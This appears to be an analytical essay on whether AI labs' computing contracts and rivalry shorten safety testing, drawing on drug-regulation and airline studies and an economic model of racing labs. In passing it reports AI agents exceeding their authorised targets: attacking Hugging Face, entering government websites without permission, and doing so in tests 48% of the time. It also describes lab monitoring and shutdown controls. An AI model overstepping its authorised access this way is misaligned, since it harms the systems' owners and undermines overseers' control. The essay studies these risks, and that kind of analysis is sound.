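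Developers also run out of tests that are hard enough. When Anthropic prepared its February 2026 risk report, its models already scored near the maximum on most of its tests of whether they could do AI research on their own, so those tests were no longer very informative. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Such a survey takes very little time and may be better evidence than a month of tests that the model passes easily, but staff can be wrong about their own company's product.

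### Releasing a model in stages

A firm can release a model to a few customers first and continue testing it before the full release. This costs less than delaying the whole release. If the first customers bring in half of the invented firm's expected profit from its new model, another week before the full release costs $15 million instead of $30 million. A staged release also uses some chips that would otherwise sit idle, so it should especially attract firms with large fixed bills.

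On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that further tests had led the company to rate GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. The rating meant that, with the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had suspected this earlier, and it added stronger safeguards. Two days after the announcement, it gave the model to a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promised access for all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days".

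A few days of use by selected customers may reveal technical faults and obvious misuse, but is unlikely to reveal problems that develop slowly. The first customers are also probably more careful than the public. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's earlier preview of the model had limited capacity and included continued testing among its protections. A preview can therefore be both a safety measure and a way to ration scarce chips, and outsiders can't easily tell the two purposes apart.

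A developer may also release a model when its tests are inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards instead of waiting for a clear answer. This can be sensible if the safeguards work, but it shifts part of the testing from the model to the safeguards.

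Monitoring can produce better tests for the next model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI systems attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Running the company's older tests for longer might not have revealed the problem.

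### Testing models that staff already use

Testing before release does not prevent harm that occurs while only the developer's staff can use a model. According to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), rapid progress has outpaced several methods of overseeing AI, and risks now emerge earlier, during development. A firm could test a model for six months before release while giving it wide access to the firm's own systems.

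*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends that outside evaluators work continuously inside AI companies and publish reports at least every three months. These evaluators would already know a company's models and methods when a release approached, so they might need only a few days with the final version. Those days would be more useful than a longer period of testing by evaluators new to the company.

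OpenAI began a limited version of this in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as participants. In September, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that several safety researchers thought the actual arrangement fell well short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

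### Rules that affect testing time

Companies largely decide how long to test their models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, lets developers design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence about it, and government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, explains this approach and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Such a law can expose rushed testing without forcing a company to delay a release.

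Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and new laws increasingly build on these documents, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades them against 65 criteria. That legal role gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises. A company that promised 30 days of testing would have to explain any shorter period to a regulator, which it could avoid by promising only "appropriate" testing.

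In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework explaining how its practices fit SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers risk assessment, reports on models and advice from outside experts, but OpenAI's announcement does not mention a minimum testing period (OpenAI, 2026). The risk assessments apply to released models, and also to some models that only OpenAI's staff use when the risk is that a model might get around human oversight.

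OpenAI described a longer series of checks on 18 November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and requires a review between stages. During research, the model runs in a closed environment. Models train without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. Before a model is used more widely inside the company, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended.

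Reviews at each stage could shorten the last one, because problems should be found sooner, but they could also add delay. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. If a company followed this strictly, much of the waiting would happen before testers had a finished model, and counting the days between the end of training and release would miss it.

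British law gives the government little power over when AI models are released. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed gaps in the law, including the lack of powers to obtain access to models, to obtain evidence of safety before release, and to stop a company. The AI Security Institute says that it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers. Its testing therefore depends on their cooperation, and a company in a hurry could presumably give it less time.

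The industry might set a common standard itself. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. A common waiting period would reduce the pressure from rivalry, because competitors would have to wait too, but firms would still have to pay their fixed computing bills. If they still pressed for shorter tests after agreeing to a common wait, those bills would become a more plausible explanation.

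Some customers may reward a slower schedule. The industry analyst Dion Hinchcliffe told CIO Dive that large businesses already prefer suppliers that can show disciplined testing. He thought even a voluntary federal review could steer their spending towards suppliers with "slower, more predictable release engineering". For a firm that sells mainly to such businesses, an extra week of testing might cost less than the cost-of-delay formula implies.

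### Computing bills and shortened tests

Accounts of OpenAI's shorter tests link them to competition and don't mention its computing bill. City AM describes a company racing to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) mentions a former OpenAI researcher's warning about an arms race. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the same explanation for AI developers in general, stating that races between them create pressure to release systems before adequate testing. It lists companies' willingness to accept known risks for profit as a separate danger.

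These accounts don't mention computing bills, but that is only weak evidence that the bills played no part. Testers know how many days they had but may not know why. An executive who shortened a test to start earning revenue sooner would probably not say so, and "competition" could include the fear of losing customers whose payments cover the bill. Better evidence about the bills' role would be an internal message linking a launch date to a data centre's opening, or a firm that repeatedly tested for less time when it had spare chips.

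The timing of the 2025 cuts also fits the claim poorly. When the Financial Times reported them, OpenAI had too few chips for its customers and had not yet signed most of its current computing contracts.

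## Studies of fixed costs and deadlines in other industries

The AI industry is too young and has too few leading firms to show reliably how money or deadlines affect testing. Drug regulators and airlines have much longer records, which researchers have used to study whether deadlines cause regulators to miss faults and whether airlines in financial trouble cut back on safety or service. These studies include uneventful cases as well as bad ones, so they are better evidence than famous disasters, which people cite because they ended badly.

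### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Until 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no deadline for reviewing a new drug. A law passed that year gave it 12 months for most drugs, later cut to 10, and six months for priority drugs, such as those for illnesses with no good treatment. Drug companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. In return, the agency had to review nine out of ten drugs on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

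In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs approved shortly before these deadlines had more safety problems after they went on sale. FDA officials challenged the data, and Carpenter and his co-authors published a correction. Using a longer run of data, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) that the deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions. For priority drugs still under review, they estimate that the rate of approval rose eightfold between the fourth month and the sixth, when decisions were due, and then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. The FDA's decisions had shown no such peak before the law.

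Among 337 drugs submitted after the law took effect, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of the other drugs of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. They had 6.92 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. At that ratio, if companies withdrew one in 100 of the other drugs, they would withdraw about 6.5 in 100 of those approved just before a deadline.

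This pattern might have arisen without any rushing, because difficult drugs take longer to review and may also turn out to be more dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues therefore accounted for the disease, the number of existing treatments and the company's experience. They also compared the drugs approved just before the deadline with drugs that the FDA had approved after a similar length of review before 1992, when it had no deadline, and reached similar results. If difficulty alone were responsible, the earlier drugs should have had the same problems.

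FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reply in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 data contain several clear errors and that the analysis leaves out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and safety problems. Two of the three had taken part in the FDA's challenge to the 2008 study, so they may have wanted to defend the agency, but that doesn't make the errors they found any less real. Safety withdrawals are rare, so a few misclassified drugs could greatly change a figure like 6.92. The evidence that deadlines cause a rush of decisions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the rush lets dangerous drugs through.

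The FDA's deadline also differs from a computing bill in when it creates pressure. The agency faces a penalty if it is one day late, and has less reason to hurry once the date has passed. An AI firm with idle chips under a take-or-pay contract loses money every week it waits, but no particular week matters more than the others. The drug studies are therefore more relevant to a firm that must meet a revenue milestone to receive a loan, or has announced a launch date, than to one that simply owes a lot for computing.

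An AI firm decides whether to release its own product and earns money from releasing it, whereas the FDA earns nothing from the drugs it approves. The firm could therefore be under more pressure than the agency, although it would lose customers and might have to pay damages if its product caused harm.

### The December rush

Regulators also hurry to finish work by dates that have no legal importance. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 US drug approvals since 1980 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators gave 18.64% of these approvals in December, compared with about 8.5% if approvals were spread evenly through the year. In the United States, they approved 45.5% more drugs in the last ten days of a month than in either of the other ten-day periods.

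The formal rules don't explain the rise in approvals in December. The FDA reports its approvals by a financial year that ends in September, and review targets vary from 210 days in the European Union to 360 in Japan. National holidays have a similar effect, but only where people celebrate them. US approvals rise in the week before Thanksgiving, and approvals in Asian countries rise in the week before Lunar New Year. Cohen and colleagues conclude that reviewers want to finish pending work before a break or a new period begins.

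Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported adverse effects, including deaths, especially those approved in a busy December after regulators had approved few drugs earlier in the year. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that the December drugs were chemically more novel. Companies also weren't timing their applications to get an easier review, since getting a December decision from the FDA usually meant applying in February, and applications didn't surge then.

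Reports of adverse effects are an imperfect measure of safety, because a popular drug will have more of them than an equally safe drug that few people take. The researchers estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 additional deaths a year, but they could not count the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. They note that if regulators are normally too cautious, a hurried review could leave the public better off. It is similarly uncertain whether delaying the release of an AI model benefits the public.

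AI model release dates can be checked for the same pattern. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released 31 flagship models between March 2024 and early December 2026. Eight came out after the 20th of the month, fewer than the 10 or 11 that an even spread would give. Ten came out in the last month of a quarter, almost exactly a third, and only one of those was in December.

However, a drug counts as approved at once, while a model needs time to bring in revenue. A firm with a quarterly revenue target would therefore do better to release a model early in the quarter, but only six of the 31 releases came in the first month of a quarter. The release dates show no sign that AI firms hurry to meet ordinary accounting deadlines, though 31 releases are too few to rule out a modest effect. A firm could also cut testing to meet a private deadline, which could fall on any day of the year.

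Both groups of researchers explain the rush by pointing out that people notice a missed deadline immediately and can easily count the drugs an agency has approved. A bad decision, by contrast, may take years to come to light, and even then it can be hard to say whose fault it was. Managers at an AI firm face the same imbalance between a late launch and a dangerous ability that testers missed.

### How long faults take to appear

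Serious faults in drugs can take years to emerge. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2011 and 2020 under a faster procedure. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them, usually by adding a warning. The median time from approval to the first action was 2.2 years. If a fault in an AI model took that long to find, a firm releasing a new flagship model every 75 days would release about ten more before finding it.

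AI firms can often find faults sooner than drug regulators, who have to wait for doctors, patients and companies to send in reports. A chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users within weeks, and its developer can search records of how they use it. A developer can also change a model on its own servers within hours or withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

This makes an early release less risky when faults show up in ordinary use and do little damage before someone fixes them. It helps much less if the first sign of a fault is a major cyberattack, or if the model's weights are already available to download. The number of corrections firms make after launch would also be a poor measure of rushed testing, because firms that watch their models closely will make more of them.

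*Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* cites studies that associate faster approvals with more safety problems after drugs go on sale. However, drugs approved quickly may have had fewer and shorter trials, which could explain the problems even if reviewers did not rush. The deadline studies address the narrower question of whether reviewers miss more when time is running out. An equivalent AI study would compare models tested for the same number of days, some under pressure to meet a launch date and some not. No AI developer has published enough about its launch plans for such a study.

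### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines offer a more direct test of whether financial pressure makes a product less safe. They can save money by cutting maintenance or training, and passengers would struggle to notice. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident rates of 35 US airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin reduces the risk of mistaking a drop in profits caused by an accident for a cause of that accident.

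A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, which for a typical airline in the early 1980s meant a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate was just short of statistical significance at the usual level. The link was stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years, which suggests that it doesn't exist simply because good managers are better at both making money and preventing accidents.

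The effect seems to depend on airline size. For small airlines, it was two to three times as large as for the whole group, while large airlines showed no clear effect. Because accidents are so rare, this difference could be due to chance, so Rose also looked at incidents, dangerous events that do not lead to serious injury or damage. Among small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents.

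Among large airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. This may be partly because careful airlines report incidents that careless ones would leave out. System cards have the same problem because AI developers write their own, so a developer that discloses many faults may be testing more thoroughly than one that discloses few.

Rose suggests two reasons why profits might affect safety less at large airlines, and they have opposite implications for a rich AI lab. Large airlines may find it easier to raise money, so a bad year doesn't force them to cut safety spending. If so, Anthropic's reserves of more than $130 billion should protect its testing too. Alternatively, government inspectors may watch large airlines more closely, making it harder for them to cut back. AI labs have no equivalent inspectors, so under this explanation even a rich lab could respond to financial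 pressure as a small airline does.

Rose's figures can't be applied directly to AI firms. OpenAI's reported operating margin in early 2026 was about −122%, while her calculation used a difference of 7.6 points. An airline losing money at that rate would soon have to stop flying, but OpenAI's investors expect losses and have agreed to fund them. A low margin at an airline usually means that business is going badly, while at an AI lab it can reflect heavy spending on research.

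Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University later studied 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007, a period with 915 accidents. He instead found that accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its profit goal, according to the university's news service. An accident became 7% less likely for every 10% by which the airline's results were above or below the goal. He found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents.

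This finding conflicts with the idea that the least profitable airlines are the most dangerous. Madsen notes that earlier studies contradicted one another. He seems to have judged each airline's goal from its recent results, but its managers may have had a different goal in mind. He thinks the pattern probably applies to other dangerous industries but did not test this.

If Madsen is right, the size of an AI firm's computing bill matters less than whether a small increase in revenue would let the firm meet a target. Loans that depend on revenue milestones create the same kind of pressure. OpenAI was about 20% below its internal revenue target in November 2026. By Madsen's account, it would have been more tempted to cut corners at 2% below.

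### Service and fares at airlines in trouble

Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, studied lost or mishandled baggage, late flights and fares at US airlines. They found that service got worse when an airline was in financial distress, but was better in bankruptcy than in distress.

US bankruptcy law may help explain the difference. An airline that files for protection can stop making many of its payments while it reorganises, and can give up aircraft leases it no longer wants. If service improves because the airline no longer has to make those payments, fixed payments probably caused some of the poor service before the filing. But a bankrupt airline also has to persuade nervous passengers to keep booking, which gives it another reason to improve.

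Poor service can cause financial trouble by driving passengers away. Phillips and Sertsios adjust for this statistically, which is less convincing than an experiment. The effect of distress on service may also vary between airlines. Ma and Wang (2023), in *Financial distress and service decisions*, try to reconcile conflicting evidence by examining how an airline's operating costs and market share change its response to distress.

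Airlines' handling of baggage and delays is a poor guide to how an AI firm would treat rare dangers. Passengers know the same day that their bags are missing and can choose another airline next time, but an AI firm's customers can't see which tests it skipped. Punctuality can also mislead as a comparison, because leaving on time is good service from an airline, whereas an AI firm may meet its launch date by leaving out a test.

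The results on fares are more relevant to idle computing, because an airline with empty seats, like a firm with idle chips, can gain by selling its unused capacity at low prices. Phillips and Sertsios found that airlines priced more aggressively when they were in financial distress, and interpret this as an attempt to increase revenue and market share quickly. All airlines have high fixed costs, though, so the comparison shows the added effect of distress rather than the effect of fixed costs alone.

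The airline evidence supports the premise that firms under financial pressure try to fill their capacity, but it doesn't show that AI firms would release new models early to do so. An airline can fill seats on its existing aircraft by discounting tickets, without putting a new type of plane into service. An AI firm with idle chips could similarly cut the price of a model it had already tested.

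## Holding models back and the pace of the whole industry

OpenAI has signed computing contracts worth about 18 times its annualised revenue. Yet in August and September 2026 it twice stopped training its strongest models, held back a new flagship and put off its stock-market listing. These decisions are hard to explain if capacity commitments push companies to deploy faster and more broadly, because each delayed or risked money that could have helped pay for the contracts.

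### OpenAI's training pauses

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

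The company gave two main reasons: July's attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during the development of any model at that level, whether or not the company planned to release it.

OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It had found that some of its agents were exceeding their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

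Both pauses concerned development, so they relate only indirectly to product releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after announcing the first pause and only 56 days after its previous flagship. During the second pause, it released GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and its personal agents, Dots. A pause in training mostly delays later models, and it can free chips for customers in the meantime.

OpenAI could have used those chips. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that by 11 September heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. When a firm's chips are already fully used, its contracts don't make waiting more expensive. The pauses are therefore good evidence that a firm with an enormous bill can slow down, but they don't show whether it would do so if its chips were idle.

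New safeguards also take up capacity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models used about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. A firm with idle chips can run the monitoring on them at little extra cost, while a firm short of chips has to serve fewer customers or do less research.

Anthropic chose differently in August. Days before OpenAI's announcement, it published a 186-page risk report and argued that it had no need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI had just had the more serious accident, which probably mattered more than the companies' computing bills. Anthropic's bill is smaller relative to its revenue than OpenAI's, which should have made it easier for Anthropic to pause.

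Anthropic accepted some delay. After its own models reached real servers during external security tests, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (2026), in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*. Moving product engineers is likely to slow new products more directly than pausing training.

### The flagship that OpenAI held back

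On 28 September, OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. This is a stronger counterexample than the training pauses, because OpenAI was holding back a product.

The next day OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. Its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra together with GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out 26 days after GPT-6 Astra, the shortest gap between any two OpenAI flagships. The company's median gap for 2026 would have been about 53 days instead of 75. The fairly steady pace of its flagship releases in 2026 is therefore partly the result of the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons.

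OpenAI's revenue fell short of its target by about $240 million a week that autumn. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have recovered a tenth of that shortfall, the seven-week delay cost the company about $170 million in revenue. OpenAI could afford that, but under the new measure of success it adopted in December, such a loss would count against a future delay.

OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to wait. It announced the delay a day before AI executives met President Trump, while governments were pressing companies to answer for misuse of their models. Releasing a model that then broke into someone's systems would have been very awkward that week. GPT-6.1 Sol also gave OpenAI something new to sell in the meantime.

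### The postponed share listing

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company postponed its listing because it needed to make safety decisions that might hurt the business. By waiting, OpenAI gave up, at least for 2026, a chance to raise a great deal of money for computing, as Anthropic did in November.

There is also a financial explanation for the delayed listing. Yildirim recounts a Wall Street Journal report from May that Friar, the finance chief, had privately suggested waiting until 2027 because of missed revenue targets and large spending commitments. If so, the computing bills helped delay the listing. By December, the Financial Times was reporting that OpenAI was struggling to complete a private funding round even after cutting its target from $30 billion to $20 billion.

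Both explanations could be true. The postponement is weaker evidence against the claim than the withheld model is, because a company with disappointing revenue might delay its listing even if it had no safety concerns.

### Models that only staff can use

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. Mills (2026) reports this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some of those involved want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others want to stop training new ones.

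Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. These employees know the companies well, but they are predicting what executives will do. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

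A firm can use its chips without releasing a model by deploying it internally, but internal use could currently replace only a small part of customer demand. A thousand researchers who used AI as heavily as OpenAI's did in October would consume about $3.3 million worth a day at public prices, or $1.2 billion a year. OpenAI's customers were paying about 40 times as much. But the median researcher's use had grown by 62% in a month, and at that rate it would be 11 times as high after five more months.

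A firm could also sell what a model produces without giving customers the model. Mills describes a possible future in which companies keep their frontier models in-house and offer outsiders products for business, science and mathematics. A firm would still earn revenue from the chips running a withheld model, so it might accept this arrangement even under pressure to fill its data centres.

Keeping a model internal doesn't necessarily slow the industry, because staff can use it to build the next model. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A firm could release nothing for a year and still make rapid progress, and the public would know less about it.

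### Policies that depend on what rivals do

Both companies' safety policies take competition into account. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied the training of stronger models to safeguards. Anthropic wrote that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models improve faster than the safeguards. The policy also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them.

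On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the commitment to pause with nonbinding safety goals, regular risk reports and, in some cases, review by outside experts. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". The policy also says that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would lead the field.

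The research centre GovAI largely accepted this reasoning. It thought an honest limit was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, but warned that firms with policies modelled on Anthropic's might now weaken theirs.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 Substack essay that recounts this history, also attributes the change to financial pressure. It notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month, and argues that the company's computing contracts make a pause expensive, since a pause could cause trouble with suppliers that are also among its largest investors.

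The dates don't fit the argument about contracts very well. Anthropic signed its current agreement with Google in March and leased chips from SpaceX in May, so it did not yet owe those sums in February. But it may already have been negotiating, and a promise to stop training would have made long contracts riskier to sign.

Anthropic took a similar position in its October filing. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will let independent evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but its other proposals for slowing down have to apply across the industry. He also thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That would be understandable in a document for investors, but it makes the filing an uncertain guide to what the company would do in a crisis.

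Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may also "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). OpenAI must first confirm that the risk level has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI added requirements that went beyond the framework.

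These policies give competitors, not computing bills, as the reason for flexibility, which supports rivalry as an explanation. They also allow one firm's computing bill to affect another firm's safeguards. If a lab with idle chips released a dangerous model early, OpenAI's clause could allow OpenAI to relax its own requirements, even if all of its own chips were in use.

### How one firm's bill can hurry another

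A rival's launch raises the cost of waiting, and raises it more for a firm with take-or-pay contracts. The firm in the earlier example sells all 100 units of its capacity each week at $1.5 million each and pays $1 million for each. Its new model would raise the price to $1.6 million, so if it still sells every unit while it waits, a week's delay costs it $10 million under either kind of contract.

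Now suppose a rival releases a better model, and the firm's sales fall to 90 units a week until it releases its own model and wins those customers back. If the firm pays by use, a week's delay now costs $15 million. If it has a take-or-pay contract and no other use for the 10 unsold units, the delay costs $25 million. The rival's launch adds $5 million to the cost of waiting under pay-by-use and $15 million under take-or-pay.

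Rivalry and fixed bills for computing capacity can each strengthen the other's effect on a company's decision to release a model early. It may therefore be impossible to say how much of that decision was due to the contract and how much to the rival.

One lab's commitments can also lead its rivals to make more of their own, since chips reserved years ahead are no longer available to them. In the short run, the shortage can slow the rivals down, because a lab that can't get chips may have to delay a model or limit its use. When the capacity arrives, several labs may have large bills at the same time.

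### The limit set by total computing supply

Firms can't all expand at once unless there are enough chips. If every chip is in use, a lab that wins a customer must turn away another customer, take chips from research or rent them from a rival.

Even when labs have spare capacity, one lab's new sales can overstate the increase in total use. Suppose two labs can each supply 100 units and each sells 80. The first releases a new model and fills its 20 spare units, taking 15 from the second lab's customers and 5 from new demand. Its sales rise by 20 units, but total use rises by only 5. The second lab now has 35 idle units instead of 20, which gives it more reason to release its own next model sooner.

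One firm's figures are a poor guide to the industry. A release can fill a company's data centre while total AI use barely changes. The release may still speed up the industry if it leads another lab to release a model sooner.

The limit on total deployment rises as suppliers build data centres and software improves. Long contracts help raise it, because suppliers and lenders are more willing to pay for a data centre when a lab has promised to use it. This is probably the main way commitments increase deployment, but it takes years and doesn't depend on any firm releasing a model early.

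More computing power may also speed up development. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper from the University of Chicago, giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of human-level AI. The added resources can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the size of the market.

When chips are scarce, wider deployment can instead slow development, and Larsen and Dean want to use this effect deliberately. The think tank IFP makes a similar proposal. If automated AI research became too dangerous, governments would encourage companies to move computing power and staff from that research to serving customers, building new applications or making AI safer. Under either plan, the public would get more AI in the near term but wait longer for stronger models.

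### Gan's model of racing labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how much faster labs develop AI when they compete. The modelled period begins with an AI model that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their computing to use for capability research. They use a fixed 5% for safety research, and the rest serves customers. Every lab's computing stock doubles every six months, whatever it does.

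Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower lab understands the dangers better when it reaches each new level of ability. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of all three labs. Arriving first improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. A one-year lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against that rival by 2.5.

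Gan asks how large a reduction in danger a lab requires before it will accept one more month of delay. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. For competing labs, the required reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The formula follows from three steps:

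1. A lab that arrives a month sooner gains r because it gets its money earlier, and κ(N − 1)π/N because it is more likely to win the prize.
2. It counts only 1/N of the danger that its speed creates, because its rivals would bear the rest of the loss.
3. It therefore waits only if the reduction in danger is N times its gain from arriving sooner.

With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a lab waits only if another month reduces cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Discounting accounts for 0.25 of those points, ignoring rivals' losses for 0.5, and the contest for the prize for 7.5. If one rule bound all the labs, moving faster would no longer help a lab win the prize and the labs would take the whole danger into account, so they would wait if another month reduced the hazard by at least 0.25 points.

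| Situation | Reduction needed to wait a month | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs compete | 8.3 points | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs compete but count the whole danger from their own research | 2.75 points | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75 points | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
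| One rule for all labs | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest between labs alone lowers it by 63 points, or 91% of the total reduction. But if the labs already count the whole danger from their own research, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the total. The contest and the labs' failure to count the whole danger multiply each other's effects, so neither has a single correct share. The contest's share is 65% when averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed.

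These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also chose the value of κ that makes competing labs spend 50% of their computing on research, so the contest by construction accounts for whatever the other two forces don't. Starting from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest's average share falls to 44%. If that chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs choose to spend 50%.

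The model partly supports Anthropic's view that slowing down has to be industry-wide. If one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve, but it is still 18 percentage points, and the rivals slow down rather than speed up. Gan assumes that every lab has the same safety standards, so his model can't test Anthropic's other argument, that a pause would leave the least careful developers in front.

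In the model, voluntary safety audits also achieve much less than a common rule. In September 2026, five AI developers and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. If the audits led every lab to spend 25% of its computing on safety, competing labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%.

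### What the model leaves out about computing bills

Labs in Gan's model earn nothing from customers along the way, have no bills to pay and have no idle chips. Their computing power grows at the same rate whatever they sell. The model therefore can't be used to test whether capacity commitments speed up releases. Adding a bill would change the results in two opposite ways.

Having to pay for computing every quarter would probably slow a lab's research. In the table, labs bound by a common rule leave about 95% of their computing for customers, compared with 45% when they compete. When four or five labs compete, they use all their computing for research and safety and leave none for customers. A lab that had to pay its suppliers couldn't do that for long unless investors covered the cost. It would have to keep chips for paying customers, so its commitments would widen deployment while holding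 back development.

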